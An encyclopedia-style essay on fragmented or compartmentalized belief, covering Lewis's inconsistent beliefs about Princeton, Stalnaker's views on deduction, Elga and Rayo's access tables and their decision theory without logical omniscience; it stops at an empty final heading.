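# Fragmented and compartmentalized belief in human minds

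## What it means for a belief system to be divided

Fragmentation, or compartmentalization, is the idea that one person can hold several conflicting sets of beliefs and act on different sets in different situations. Philosophers use the idea to explain how ordinary, sensible people can contradict themselves without noticing and without coming to much harm.

The stock example of a divided belief system comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who described his own inconsistent beliefs about Princeton, New Jersey, in his 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators*. He once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees.

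Even with this generous tolerance of 20 degrees, Lewis's three beliefs could not all be true, although any two of them could. A railroad that runs roughly north-south can lean at most 20 degrees from the north-south line. A street that runs roughly east-west can lean at most 20 degrees from the east-west line, so it is always at least 70 degrees from north-south. The street and the railroad must therefore differ by at least 70 − 20 = 50 degrees, but roughly parallel lines can differ by at most 20. Once Lewis considered the three beliefs together, he concluded that both the street and the railroad ran roughly northeast-southwest. He kept the belief that they were roughly parallel and gave up the other two, because a line at 45 degrees is 25 degrees outside the tolerance for either north-south or east-west.

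Lewis said little about how he had behaved in the meantime, only that different parts of his system of beliefs "came into action in different situations". Andy Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* drops the "roughly" and describes the behavior in more detail. When someone on Nassau Street asks Lewis which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. When someone asks him on the train, he points along the tracks. In both places he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he sets off at right angles to get from one to the other. A stranger who met him only on the street, or only on the train, would think he had an ordinary picture of the town, but the two pictures differ by a ninety-degree rotation.

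Two people can hold the same kind of contradictory beliefs but divide them differently. In *Against fragmentation*, Aaron Norby imagines a man called Magellan who believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west, and that they are parallel. Magellan sometimes gives directions that would be right if the streets met at right angles, and sometimes directions that would be right if they were parallel. Lewis, by contrast, relies on his two lines being parallel wherever he is. So to predict how someone will act, one has to know which of their contradictory beliefs the person uses together, as well as what those beliefs are.

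### One map for everything

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. A belief need not be serious or even conscious; most people at a desk believe that there is a desk. In *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931) tied belief to action, describing a basic belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". He argued that "all men are mortal" is not a belief of this sort, because it covers endless cases and nobody can steer by an endless map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) traces his link between belief and action to the American pragmatist Charles Peirce, who held that beliefs guide actions.

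Philosophers have two standard ways of making the map precise. One uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Before Lewis knows anything about Princeton, he leaves open, for every direction, worlds in which Nassau Street runs that way. To believe that it runs east-west is to rule out the worlds in which it does not, and the worlds that remain make up his picture of how things are. The other way uses credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains them in terms of bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the restaurant is open. A person's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability.

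Either approach normally represents a person's beliefs at any one time with a single set of worlds or a single credence function (an assignment of credences to propositions). Egan calls this a unified model. It uses that one set or function to explain everything the person does because of their beliefs, from answering a question to choosing a road, so all the beliefs are "always on".

Representing beliefs as a set of worlds also makes them closed, meaning that a person believes everything that follows from what they already believe. Suppose that in every world Lewis leaves open, Nassau Street runs east-west and the tracks run parallel to it. Then the tracks run east-west in all of those worlds, so on this model he already believes that they do, without having to infer it. This fits poorly with where he points on the train.

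The model breaks down when it includes all three of Lewis's beliefs. No possible world makes all three true, so the set of worlds is empty. Every proposition holds trivially in every member of an empty set, so the model implies that Lewis believed everything, which he explicitly denied. Credences do only slightly better. At most two of the three beliefs are true in any possible world, so coherent credences in them can add up to no more than 2. Lewis could have a credence of two-thirds in each, but not 0.9 in each, because that adds up to 2.7. But someone who was only two-thirds sure of each belief would presumably hedge when a stranger asked for directions.

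A single map, even one with contradictions on it, cannot account for the difference between Lewis's two sensible patterns of behavior in two places. One could allow a contradictory map by admitting impossible worlds into the set or by letting credences break the laws of probability. But as Egan points out, Lewis does not act like a man who thinks that Princeton has an impossible shape. He does not pick directions at random, give up, or read about exotic geometries. It is hard even to say what acting on a contradiction would involve, such as how someone would set off for a station that both is and is not to the north.

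A theorist who keeps the unified model must therefore explain one of the patterns by what Lewis believes and the rest in some other way. But pointing north from the train seems to express a belief as much as pointing north from the street does. Lewis himself gave up the single map and said that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, each consistent.

People use different maps for different purposes, and Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, thinks they generally should. His example is the Melways, a thick street directory that most people in Melbourne kept in the car. It was excellent for driving but useless for hiking, because it was heavy, left out many trails and showed almost nothing about the hills. Using more than one map is harmless as long as the maps agree where they overlap, which Lewis's two maps of Princeton did not.

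### Ignorance, changes of mind and lapses of memory

Lewis's divided belief resembles several more familiar failings, including ignorance. But someone who did not know which way Nassau Street ran would hesitate or look for the sun, whereas Lewis has an answer in both places.

It is harder to classify someone who has the right information but does not use it. Egan describes a very capable friend who was watching a movie at home when a thunderstorm cut the power. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and flipped the switch on the computer. The friend clearly knew that computers need electricity, and would naturally recognize the mistake on seeing the dead screen. Yet going upstairs was a deliberate act, which made sense only if the computer was likely to work. The friend knew all the relevant facts but did not use them, and perhaps also believed, for a minute or so, that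 the computer would work. But the friend had no settled contrary opinion, of the kind Lewis had about the railroad, that would return the next time the power went out.

The unified model allows a person to have one credence function on Monday and another on Tuesday, provided that what happened in between would plausibly lead from the first to the second. But Lewis learns nothing on the way to the station that supports rotating his mental map of the town by a right angle, and he would rotate it back on the way home. A more direct test is to look at the dispositions he has at a single time. While he stands on Nassau Street, it is already true that he would point along the tracks if he were on the train. Egan mostly relies on such simultaneous dispositions, because when an example stretches over days, people can dispute what the person learned in between.

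Memory also poses a problem for the unified model. Egan's Lucille has seen *The Sound of Music*. When asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says that she doesn't know. When asked whether the name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Both questions call for the same information, but no single credence explains both replies, since a high one doesn't fit the "I don't know" and a low one doesn't fit the "yes". Still, Lucille does not contradict herself about the name in the way that Lewis contradicts himself about the town. She has no rival name in mind, and whether she recalls the right one depends on which question she is asked.

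Lucille and Lewis both illustrate a point central to the theory in Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and information access* (2019). An explanation of what people do must specify both the information they have and the conditions under which they can access it. Contradictory belief is then the most dramatic form of something much more common, which is having information that one can access only under some conditions.

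It is unclear how much fragments can explain about why people miss the logical consequences of what they know. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds them a promising approach but still "a crude simplification", because the typical person can put together two or three relevant facts and fails only at seven or eight. Lewis had only three to put together, so it seems unlikely that he failed because there were too many.

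### Two views of what a belief is

So far "belief" has meant whatever guides a person's behavior, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Dispositionalists say that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in the ways typical of someone who believes it. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) says a man believes there is beer in the fridge if he tends to go there when he wants one, says "yes" when someone asks whether there is any, feels surprised to find the shelf empty, and so on. What happens inside his head to produce these dispositions does not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. Nobody knows what he has in place of a brain, yet it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. On this view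 belief comes in degrees, much as personality traits do. Schwitzgebel once knew the last name of his college roommate's best friend, but over the years he became unable to recall it, then less and less able to pick it out from similar names, and he didn't stop believing it at any particular moment.

Representationalists think that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to have a mental representation with that content, stored and ready for use in reasoning and planning. Schwitzgebel rejects this view but concedes that it is probably the dominant one. Jerry Fodor, one of its best-known defenders, took the representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought; others think they are more like maps. The difference matters for the Princeton example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moving a mountain on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction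 of the hike to the oasis. Rewriting a sentence about the mountain changes nothing else until someone works out the consequences. A mind that stores sentences can therefore easily keep "the tracks run north-south" alongside other sentences that rule it out, whereas a mind that stores maps would seem to need at least two of them and some way of relating one to the other.

People explain and predict one another by their beliefs, so it matters whether someone in Lewis's position has beliefs at all. On what Norby calls the classical view, people act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. No way of acting could do that for all of Lewis's beliefs at once. If he therefore has no beliefs, neither do a great many other people, and we lose the obvious explanation of why he walked at right angles to the street to reach the tracks. Fragmentationists answer that he held all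 three beliefs and that some of them guided only part of what he did. Many representationalists can also accept the contradiction, since a mind could in principle store both a representation and its negation. Schwitzgebel disagrees. Nobody can have the complete profile of an introvert and of an extravert at the same time, and in his view a person who calls a road north-south when asked one way and east-west when asked another is somewhere between believing and not believing. Once we have described how the person acts like each kind of believer, he argues, saying that the person believes both adds nothing. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that his attempt to repair dispositionalism fails. Norby objects to the fragments themselves, which he suspects are a figurative way of repeating that a man acts on a belief in some situations and not in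 others, though he admits that the classical view seems to offer no explanation of Magellan's case either.

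## Lewis and Stalnaker: several consistent systems of belief in one person

Lewis told the story of Nassau Street to work out what people with inconsistent beliefs can safely infer. In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything. Suppose someone accepts both that Nassau Street runs east-west and that it does not. From the first belief, it follows that either Nassau Street runs east-west or the moon is made of cheese. Combined with the second belief, this implies that the moon is made of cheese. The same steps would prove any other claim, but people with inconsistent beliefs do not reason this way.

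### Keeping the logic and dividing the beliefs

One answer is to weaken the logic. Relevantist logicians reject the inference from a contradiction to an arbitrary conclusion. They also reject the last step of the argument about the moon, from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". At first they objected only that the premises of some classical inferences are irrelevant to the conclusion. By the time Lewis wrote, several of them made the stronger objection that these inferences can lead from truth to falsehood. If A is somehow both true and false, then "A or B" and "not A" are both true, but B may be simply false.

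Lewis thought that nothing could literally be both true and false, and he refused to argue the point. He took more seriously the milder idea that a sentence and its negation can both be true *according to* some body of information, such as an encyclopedia, a data bank or a person's beliefs. He agreed with the relevantists that a useful notion of "true according to" should cover whatever the body of information explicitly contains and at least some of what follows from that, without letting a single contradiction make everything true according to it.

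Lewis himself met these conditions by dividing the information into fragments and leaving the logic within each fragment unchanged. A sentence is true according to the whole if it is true according to at least one fragment. Reasoning can go wrong only when it combines premises from fragments that disagree.

Lewis argued that weakening the logic does not address the source of the trouble. The step from "A" and "B" to "A and B" is as relevant as an inference can be, yet by using it he would have combined three ordinary beliefs about Princeton into a belief in an impossible town. But the relevantists' strictest logic rules out the inference from any premise to "B or not B", which is irrelevant but harmless, because an inference with one premise cannot mix fragments. Lewis was inclined to go further and say that people contain their inconsistencies entirely by fragmentation, with full classical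 logic inside every fragment. He admitted that this stronger view "would take some strenuous defending" and did not try to defend it.

The drawback is that the usual rule for "and" fails, because someone can believe A and believe B without believing "A and B". Lewis mentioned an alternative that avoids this by counting as believed only what is true according to *every* fragment. But then, of his three beliefs, only the one about parallel lines would count as a belief. The two about directions would not, even though he took both for granted.

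### Stalnaker on belief and action

Robert Stalnaker came to the idea of fragmented belief through his theory of what belief is. He addressed the difficulty that led him to it in the fifth chapter of his 1984 book *Inquiry*, a chapter Cambridge University Press later reprinted as *The Problem of Deduction* (2012). On his view, to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. A belief also has to depend on the world in the right way, so that under ideal conditions a person believes P only if P is true.

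This second requirement leads to closure, as a thermometer illustrates. If a thermometer reads 25 degrees only when the room is at 25 degrees, then it reads 25 only when the room is above 20, without having to calculate anything. Similarly, if someone is in a state only when P is true, they are in it only when the consequences of P are true. Stalnaker therefore thought that closure followed from the nature of belief and was not just a side effect of modeling beliefs with sets of worlds.

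Yet people miss consequences of what they believe. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, give the example of first-year students who accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing Fermat's Last Theorem. Stalnaker first explained such cases as ignorance about words or symbols. A necessary truth holds in every possible world, so on his view everyone already believes it, but they may not know that a particular sentence expresses it. For example, *Logical omniscience*, by Schwarz, notes that someone who says "I don't know if a dodecahedron has 12 faces" may simply not know what "dodecahedron" means.

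Stalnaker saw that this explanation was not enough. He considered a system of logic in which he knows that each axiom expresses a necessary truth, and that the rules of inference lead from such sentences only to others of the same kind. Every theorem of the system must then express a necessary truth. If he knew everything that followed from what he knew, he would know this of each theorem, even those with enormously long proofs. "But of course I know no such thing," he wrote.

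He therefore gave up the assumption that everything a person knows is available at once. A person can be in "two stable belief states" at the same time, each of which explains what they would do in a different kind of situation. In a 1991 paper, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses, he described the whole difficulty as one of access, in which people have information that their computational limits prevent them from using.

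Stalnaker later illustrated the idea with a simple machine. One component registers whether a number is odd or even, and another does the same for a second number. Together, the two results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing the machine does can depend on this until someone adds a third component that takes both results as inputs.

### A model of Lewis's Princeton

A simplified Princeton illustrates the model. Its street and tracks can each run only east-west or north-south, so there are four possible towns. A fragment is the set of towns it leaves open. In Lewis's own division of his beliefs, which Egan follows, the street fragment contains only the town where both lines run east-west, and the train fragment contains only the town where both run north-south. (Realistic fragments would contain a great many worlds, differing in all the ways about which Lewis had no opinion.)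 Lewis believes a proposition if at least one fragment contains only towns where it is true.

| Proposition | True throughout the street fragment? | True throughout the train fragment? | Does Lewis believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The street runs east-west | Yes | No | Yes |
| The tracks run north-south | No | Yes | Yes |
| The street and tracks are parallel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The street does not run east-west | No | Yes | Yes |
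| The street runs east-west and the tracks run north-south | No | No | No |
| The street both does and does not run east-west | No | No | No |
| The street either does or does not run east-west | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lewis believes that the street runs east-west and also believes that it does not. But he does not believe the contradiction that it both does and does not, because no possible town makes that true and each fragment of his beliefs allows at least one possible town. He also does not believe that the moon is made of cheese, since both fragments allow worlds with an ordinary moon.

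Inferences from two premises can fail even when the fragments do not disagree. Bjerring and Tang imagine someone who knows in one fragment that it is raining, and in another that if it rains, AC Milan's game will be canceled. The first fragment leaves open that the game goes ahead in the rain, and the second that it goes ahead on a dry day. Neither rules out the game, so the person does not know that it will be canceled. Combining the fragments keeps only the worlds that belong to both, and in all of those it is raining and the game is canceled. Lewis could not combine his fragments this way because no possible town fit both, so he had to give up some of what he believed.

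Within a fragment, a person who believes P also believes everything that follows from P, however hard it is to work out. If P is true in every world of the fragment, and Q is true in every world where P is, then Q is true in every world of the fragment. The same applies to whatever follows from several premises in the same fragment taken together. And since a necessary truth holds in every world, every fragment contains all of them. Stalnaker therefore needs his point about words and symbols as well as his fragments.

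Even the Princeton case gives the model some trouble. The street fragment implies that the tracks do not run north-south, so on this model Lewis must have believed that too. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* objects that he may never have drawn the inference, and so may never have been disposed to say so or act on it, though it admits that nobody knows enough about his behavior to be sure. It would help to know what he would have said if asked on Nassau Street which way the railroad ran. "East-west" would fit the model. If he would have said "north-south" from memory, his fragments were not divided simply by where he was, and we would have to divide them differently.

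One can also draw the fragments differently. Norby puts the beliefs about direction in one fragment and the belief that the lines are parallel in another. In the Princeton example, the first fragment then contains only the town where the street runs east-west and the tracks north-south, and the second contains both of the towns where the lines are parallel. Lewis still has all three original beliefs, but some of his other beliefs change. He now believes that the lines meet at right angles, and he no longer believes that the street does not run east-west.

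A list of a person's fragments is incomplete because it does not specify when the person uses each one. Egan points out that Lewis might have a counterpart who has the same two maps but uses the train map on the street and the street map on the train. To tell the two men apart, a model has to pair each fragment with the behavior it guides, as Elga and Rayo do in their access tables.

### Why one contradictory map is not enough

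Someone could keep a single system of beliefs by letting it be inconsistent and not closed under logical consequence. Lewis's sensible behavior in each place already counts against this, but Egan's argument is stronger in cases without a contradiction.

Giving up closure does not help explain the case of Lucille, who could recognize the name Gretl but not recall it, because she doesn't need to infer anything. A single system still has to contain the belief about the name or lack it. Fragmentation avoids this problem because the fragment that guides her answer to the yes-or-no question contains only worlds in which the child is called Gretl, while the one that guides her answer to the open question leaves other names possible.

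The example of the friend who went upstairs to use the computer during a power outage is less decisive. A theorist who gives up closure but keeps a single system can say that the friend believed all the premises and had not yet drawn the conclusion. That explains why the friend did not expect the computer to fail, but not quite why the friend expected it to work, as Egan thinks the trip upstairs requires. Still, the friend might have gone up out of habit, without expecting anything in particular.

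Schwarz has a related complaint about impossible worlds. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. If he thought the move was safe because he left open an impossible situation, it is hard to say what that situation was. He knew that the opponent's bishop could reach the crucial square and would have agreed with every later step if someone had pointed it out. He had all the information he needed but had not put it together.

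The best example of two systems of belief operating at once also comes from chess. Stalnaker's 1991 paper describes a shrewd but inarticulate chess player, whom Egan calls Ron. Ron plays excellent chess in the common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. Judging by his play, he has a rich set of sound beliefs about strategy, but his advice suggests a set of bad ones.

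A defender of the unified model could explain some divided behavior as a series of changes of mind. Lewis elsewhere described a man who is disposed to act as if he were deathly ill and also as if he were perfectly healthy. As Bjerring and Tang tell it, he might be a hypochondriac in the morning and cheerful in the evening, so perhaps he changes his mind twice a day. But Ron cannot be changing his mind between one sentence of advice and the next move on his own board. Good chess involves responding to threats and making plans, which we normally explain by what people believe, so it is hard to attribute his play to skill instead of belief. We also cannot identify fragments with places or times, because Ron uses both of his in the same chair at the same moment.

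### The bad chess player

A player who is simply bad at chess is much harder for the theory to explain than Ron. In *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* (2004), Schwarz doubted that all reasoning consists of putting fragments together. He thought fragmentation should be a last resort in explaining behavior. If a man says he is a vegetarian while eating a steak, we would first suppose that he means something odd by "vegetarian". Schwarz was more willing to accept fragments in split-brain patients, who can point correctly at an object while sincerely saying they have no idea where it is.

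Schwarz's counterexample is his own bad chess. He knows the rules and can see where the pieces are. Together these imply that one move is better than another, but he chooses the worse one. If fragmentation explains the mistake, the fragment that guided his choice must have lacked some of the rules or some of the positions. Schwarz says this is false, because he took both into account.

A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that bad players fail to look far enough ahead. One player might anticipate thirty moves and another only three, though both know the rules and the position. Schwarz replied that this does not help the fragmentation theory, because the rules and the position already imply which move is better. On that theory, a player who has both in one fragment has nothing left to find out by looking ahead.

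A defender could insist that Schwarz did not take *all* of the rules and positions into account together. He may have checked where the bishop could go and, separately, where his king could escape to. By Schwarz's own standard, fragments have to show up in behavior, and a person who walks into checkmate is not behaving like someone who has put everything together. But it is hard to identify the fact he was missing, because if asked about any one rule or piece while he was deciding, he would have answered correctly.

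The defender could make the fragments smaller, so that no fragment contains enough to imply the better move. Schwarz objected that this would require almost as many fragments as there are mathematical beliefs, with no reason to posit them except to save the theory. Bjerring and Tang support this objection with a proof. Even if a fragment contains only two premises and a few simple rules of inference, it also contains every conclusion that one can reach from them, including some that no ordinary person could work out. Separating the premises from the rules would avoid this, but it would make people too stupid, because nothing would then guarantee that someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, will conclude that it has many fountains.

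The chess case is further complicated because it is a necessary truth that one move is better than another in a given position, so every fragment already contains it. Stalnaker would have to say that the player lacks information about how some sentence or symbol represents that truth. Schwarz doubted that this could work for a Martian who reasons without knowing anything about symbols. Stalnaker did allow that the representations need not be linguistic, so he could reply that the Martian lacks information about its own mental pictures or diagrams, though this would not be easy to check.

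The most convincing defense is to concede, as Stalnaker did in 2021, that fragments do not explain every failure of reasoning. In his example, a machine registers each number in a single component, which thereby has the information whether that number is prime. But the machine cannot use this information without further computing parts. It fails because it cannot perform the calculation, not because the information is divided among components. The bad chess player seems to be in much the same position. He has the rules in mind and can see the pieces, but lacks the time or ability to work out what they imply.

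*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* goes further and argues that limits on processing can explain all such cases, including Lewis's, without fragments. On this account, Lewis had three beliefs but had not yet performed the mental operations that would have exposed the conflict. This plausibly explains why he failed to notice the contradiction. It does less to explain why he would point one way on the street and another on the train, because we still need to know which of his beliefs guided him in each place.

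## Elga and Rayo: what a person can use depends on the situation

Lewis pointed one way on Nassau Street and another way on the train, so a theory of what he believed has to specify which information he could use in each place. The philosophers Elga and Rayo do this with a table. They first observe that how we store information affects what we can do with it. Their first example is the telephone directory of the early 1980s, when hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which listed people by number instead of by name. A hacker could look up the owner of a number, call it, and use the name to win the person's trust. An ordinary phone book contains the same listings, but finding the owner of 545-3899 in one might require reading hundreds of pages.

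### Access tables

Human memory has the same limitation. Jack rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. But he can't recall her name when asked who lives in 23-H. He could deliver a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

An access table pairs each access condition with the information available in it. A short one for Jack looks like this:

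| Access condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| He hears a name and has to give the apartment | The person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden |
| He hears an apartment number and has to give the name | Nothing relevant |

The table, combined with what Jack wants, predicts what he will do, but it does not specify how his brain stores the name. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, who pointed out that a customer who needs a book quickly does not care whether the seller keeps copies in a warehouse or prints them on demand.

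As with Lucille and the name Gretl, a list of Jack's beliefs cannot account for both of his replies unless it includes the conditions under which he can use them. This is true even if he came to believe that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H only when he heard her name. Something about him beforehand must still explain why the name prompted the belief so easily when the apartment number did not. The obvious explanation is that he had a memory he could recall in response to one question but not the other, and this explanation also depends on the conditions.

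Word puzzles work in a similar way. Most people have to think when asked whether any English word ends in "mt", although they have known the word "dreamt" and its spelling for years. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they would have thought they already knew that. According to Elga and Rayo, people who solve the puzzle make old information available for a new purpose.

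Access tables can also represent what people can do but cannot describe. Elga and Rayo mention a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition, who could not report the angle of a slot or hold a card at the same angle, but could easily put the card into the slot. The case of cyclists is closer to Lewis's, because cyclists have contrary information for riding and for explaining how to ride. To turn right, a cyclist typically starts by steering left. All competent cyclists do this, but most describe the opposite when they explain it.

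### Two witnesses

The conditions matter most when someone's information conflicts. Elga and Rayo imagine two witnesses to a crime. The first confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from lineups, but when she works with a police artist, she just as confidently produces a sketch of a man with a fat, beardless face. The second witness does the reverse with the beard, picking beardless men from lineups and producing sketches of bearded ones.

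| Access condition | First witness | Second witness |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the culprit out of a lineup | He had a beard | He had no beard |
| Describing the culprit for a sketch | He had no beard | He had a beard |

Neither witness is simply unsure, because an unsure witness would hesitate or decline to answer. Both are confused about the beard, and one could also say that each believes both that the man had a beard and that he did not. But these descriptions fit the two witnesses equally well, so they cannot explain why the two behave differently, for example when they see a bearded suspect in a lineup.

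### Why one row is not enough for belief

Under Lewis's rule, a person believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment. Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding rule for access tables, and the word puzzle shows why. Suppose a woman is staring at four blanks followed by the letters M and T, and cannot fill them in. When the word "dreamt" is on her mind, she has a high credence that it is an English word with that spelling. When it is not, the information available to her gives this a low credence and its negation a high one. If one row were enough for belief, she would be confident that "dreamt" is *not* an English word with that spelling. But she has no such opinion and would happily use the word in an essay. Requiring every row to agree also fails, because then she would not count as knowing the word at all.

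Elga and Rayo suggest a looser test instead. We should attribute a set of beliefs to someone if the behavior we would expect from a person with those beliefs is similar enough to what the access table predicts. This is close to Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, but they offer the test only as a useful heuristic, because they think the relation between tables and beliefs is too messy for any simple principle.

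The looser test partly answers the objection that Lewis's street fragment commits him to a belief about the railroad that he may never have formed. Elga and Rayo can deny that he had this belief, because he did not generally act as if it were true. But the street row would still predict that he would act on it while on Nassau Street.

### Competence without omniscience

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn access tables into a theory of rational choice. They begin with an example in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. It is obviously permissible for Watson to look at the note.

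Standard decision theory implies that Watson should not look at the note. It requires a person's credences to obey the laws of probability and recommends the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are. As those laws are usually applied, every logical truth has a credence of 1. The theory therefore treats Watson as already certain of the solution, so looking at the note would waste a little effort.

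If Watson's credences could break the laws of probability, he could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which would be irrational for anyone who understands "and". The value he assigns to an option could also depend on how we describe it. If he has to press a piano key with the ring finger of his left hand, he could assign one value to using that hand's second finger from the left and another to using its fourth finger from the right, even though they are the same finger.

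It would be better to require him to respect obvious entailments but not difficult ones. Elga and Rayo prove that no single credence function can satisfy the first demand without going much further. Let q(A) be his credence in the sentence A. He respects the entailment from A to B if q(A) ≤ q(B), so that he is at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise. Now take a long proof in which each line obviously entails the next. If he respects every step, then

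q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ), and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ).

If he is certain of the first line, he must be certain of the last, however hard it is to see the connection.

The proof depends on using the same q at every step, but an access table has a separate credence function for each row. Elga and Rayo write P_c for the credences available in access condition c. Under their choice rule, a person in condition c should maximize expected utility relative to P_c. If the table has only one row, this is the standard rule.

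Elga and Rayo allow Watson to be uncertain about logical truths, even though each P_c obeys the laws of probability, by considering his credence that a *sentence* is true. In some possible worlds people use "and" or "not" differently, and a sentence that is actually contradictory could be true there. Watson can therefore leave open that the sentence is true, as long as the information available to him does not rule out all of those worlds. This is a version of Stalnaker's point about words and symbols.

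How much a person has to rule out depends on which sentences are salient, meaning the ones they are attending to. An "obviousness function" O assigns to each condition c the logical information O_c that is obvious in it. Since the person is certain of this information, P_c(O_c) = 1. In the simplest version of the theory, anyone who understands "and", "or" and "not" must have an O_c which guarantees that these words work normally when applied to the salient sentences. If A and B are salient, this has the following consequences, where P_c[A] is the credence that A is true:

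- P_c[not A] = 1 − P_c[A]
- P_c[A or B] = P_c[A] + P_c[B] − P_c[A and B]
- P_c[A and B] is no higher than P_c[A] or P_c[B]

Elga and Rayo call this local coherence and prove that it is equivalent to their requirement. Coherence for all sentences at once would again make the person logically omniscient.

Suppose someone is attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy and rainy", each as a whole. They must see that the two sentences joined by "and" entail "it is windy and rainy". They do not have to see that this entails "it is rainy", because they are not attending to that sentence separately. Once they attend to it, they are in a different condition, with a different row. The two steps hold in different credence functions, so we cannot chain them together. Elga and Rayo admit that the example is a little artificial, since few people could think about wind and rain together without thinking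 about rain.

Their more serious example is Gottlob Frege, who invented a system of logic and understood it as well as anyone, but didn't know it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell told him in a letter in 1902. In their model, Frege's competence came from his table as a whole rather than from any one row. Each obvious inference in the system appears in some row, but before the letter no row that he was using contained all the information he needed to derive the contradiction.

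Sinan Dogramaci pointed out to Elga and Rayo, using an example from poker, that even local coherence is too demanding for people. A player is about to receive a card from a shuffled deck and is attending to two sentences, "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". Her credences in them are 4/52 and 13/52, and her credence that the card is the ace of hearts is 1/52. Local coherence requires her credence that it is an ace or a heart to be 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. But a sensible player might not have done the sum. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limit of their toy model and expect that an accurate account of what is obvious to ordinary people would be too messy to state concisely.

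In *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, Egan (2021) suspects that everyone he knows, including some sophisticated logicians, would fail Elga and Rayo's test. He would prefer a test that measures degrees of competence to one that people pass or fail.

### Watson's bet

Elga and Rayo treat thinking as a change in the access table. Whenever someone enters a new condition c, every row of the table is conditionalized on O_c. In each row, worlds incompatible with O_c get credence 0, and the remaining credences are rescaled to add up to 1. In symbols, P_d(·) becomes P_d(· | O_c) for every condition d.

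In their main example, one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

S means that it is sunny, W that it is windy, & means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The sentence is a contradiction, because the left half is equivalent to S, the last part is equivalent to W, and the part between them means that S and W are not both true. But Watson cannot see this at a glance.

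His starting credence could be almost anything. For example, in a model from one of Elga and Rayo's appendices, Watson initially treats the truth of each sentence as a separate toss of a fair coin, even when one sentence is part of another. If *n* sentences are salient and they leave out some part of the long one, his credence in the long one is at least 1/2ⁿ. When only the long sentence is salient, his credence in it is exactly 1/2. The expected gain from the bet is then ½ × £100 − £5 = £45, so he should take it under the choice rule.

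Suppose that he instead works through the sentence from the outside in. The same model gives these results:

| What Watson attends to | What he learns | His credence in the long sentence | Expected gain from the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | Nothing about its parts | 1/2 | £45 |
| The two halves | Both halves have to be true | 1/4 | £20 |
| ¬(W & S) and (S & W) ∨ W | Both have to be true for the right half to be true | 1/8 | £7.50 |
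| S & ¬W and S | Either is enough for the left half to be true | 3/16 | £13.75 |
| S and ¬W | The left half amounts to S | 1/8 | £7.50 |
| W & S, W and S | The middle part rules out S and W together | 1/8 | £7.50 |
| S & W and W | The last part amounts to W | 0 | −£5 |

His credence even rises when he notices that the left half can be true in more than one way. It reaches 0 only at the last step, and until then the choice rule still favors betting over walking away. Elga and Rayo have him start with the smallest parts. If he worked in that order, the coin-toss model would keep his credence at 1/2 until he connected the two halves to the whole sentence, and then it would drop straight to 0.

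Watson can also choose to keep thinking before he bets, and he has a reason to do so. Suppose he expects a full analysis to settle whether the sentence is true. If he bets immediately, he has a one-in-two chance of wasting £5, so the analysis is worth £2.50 to him, and he should do it if he values avoiding the effort at less than that. Elga and Rayo also apply the choice rule to each step of his thinking. Watson could attend to a new part of the sentence, return to an old one or enjoy a childhood memory, and the best option depends on what his current row implies about the likely results. They acknowledge a threat of regress, since deciding what to think about also takes thought.

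The choice rule assesses people by the information they are using, even when they should be using other information. In Egan's example, he has promised to pick up his children from school but is working on his comments and not thinking about the promise. Relative to the information in his current row, working is the best choice. Yet he has plainly done something wrong, and the rule provides no way to identify the mistake.

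### The 2023 objection

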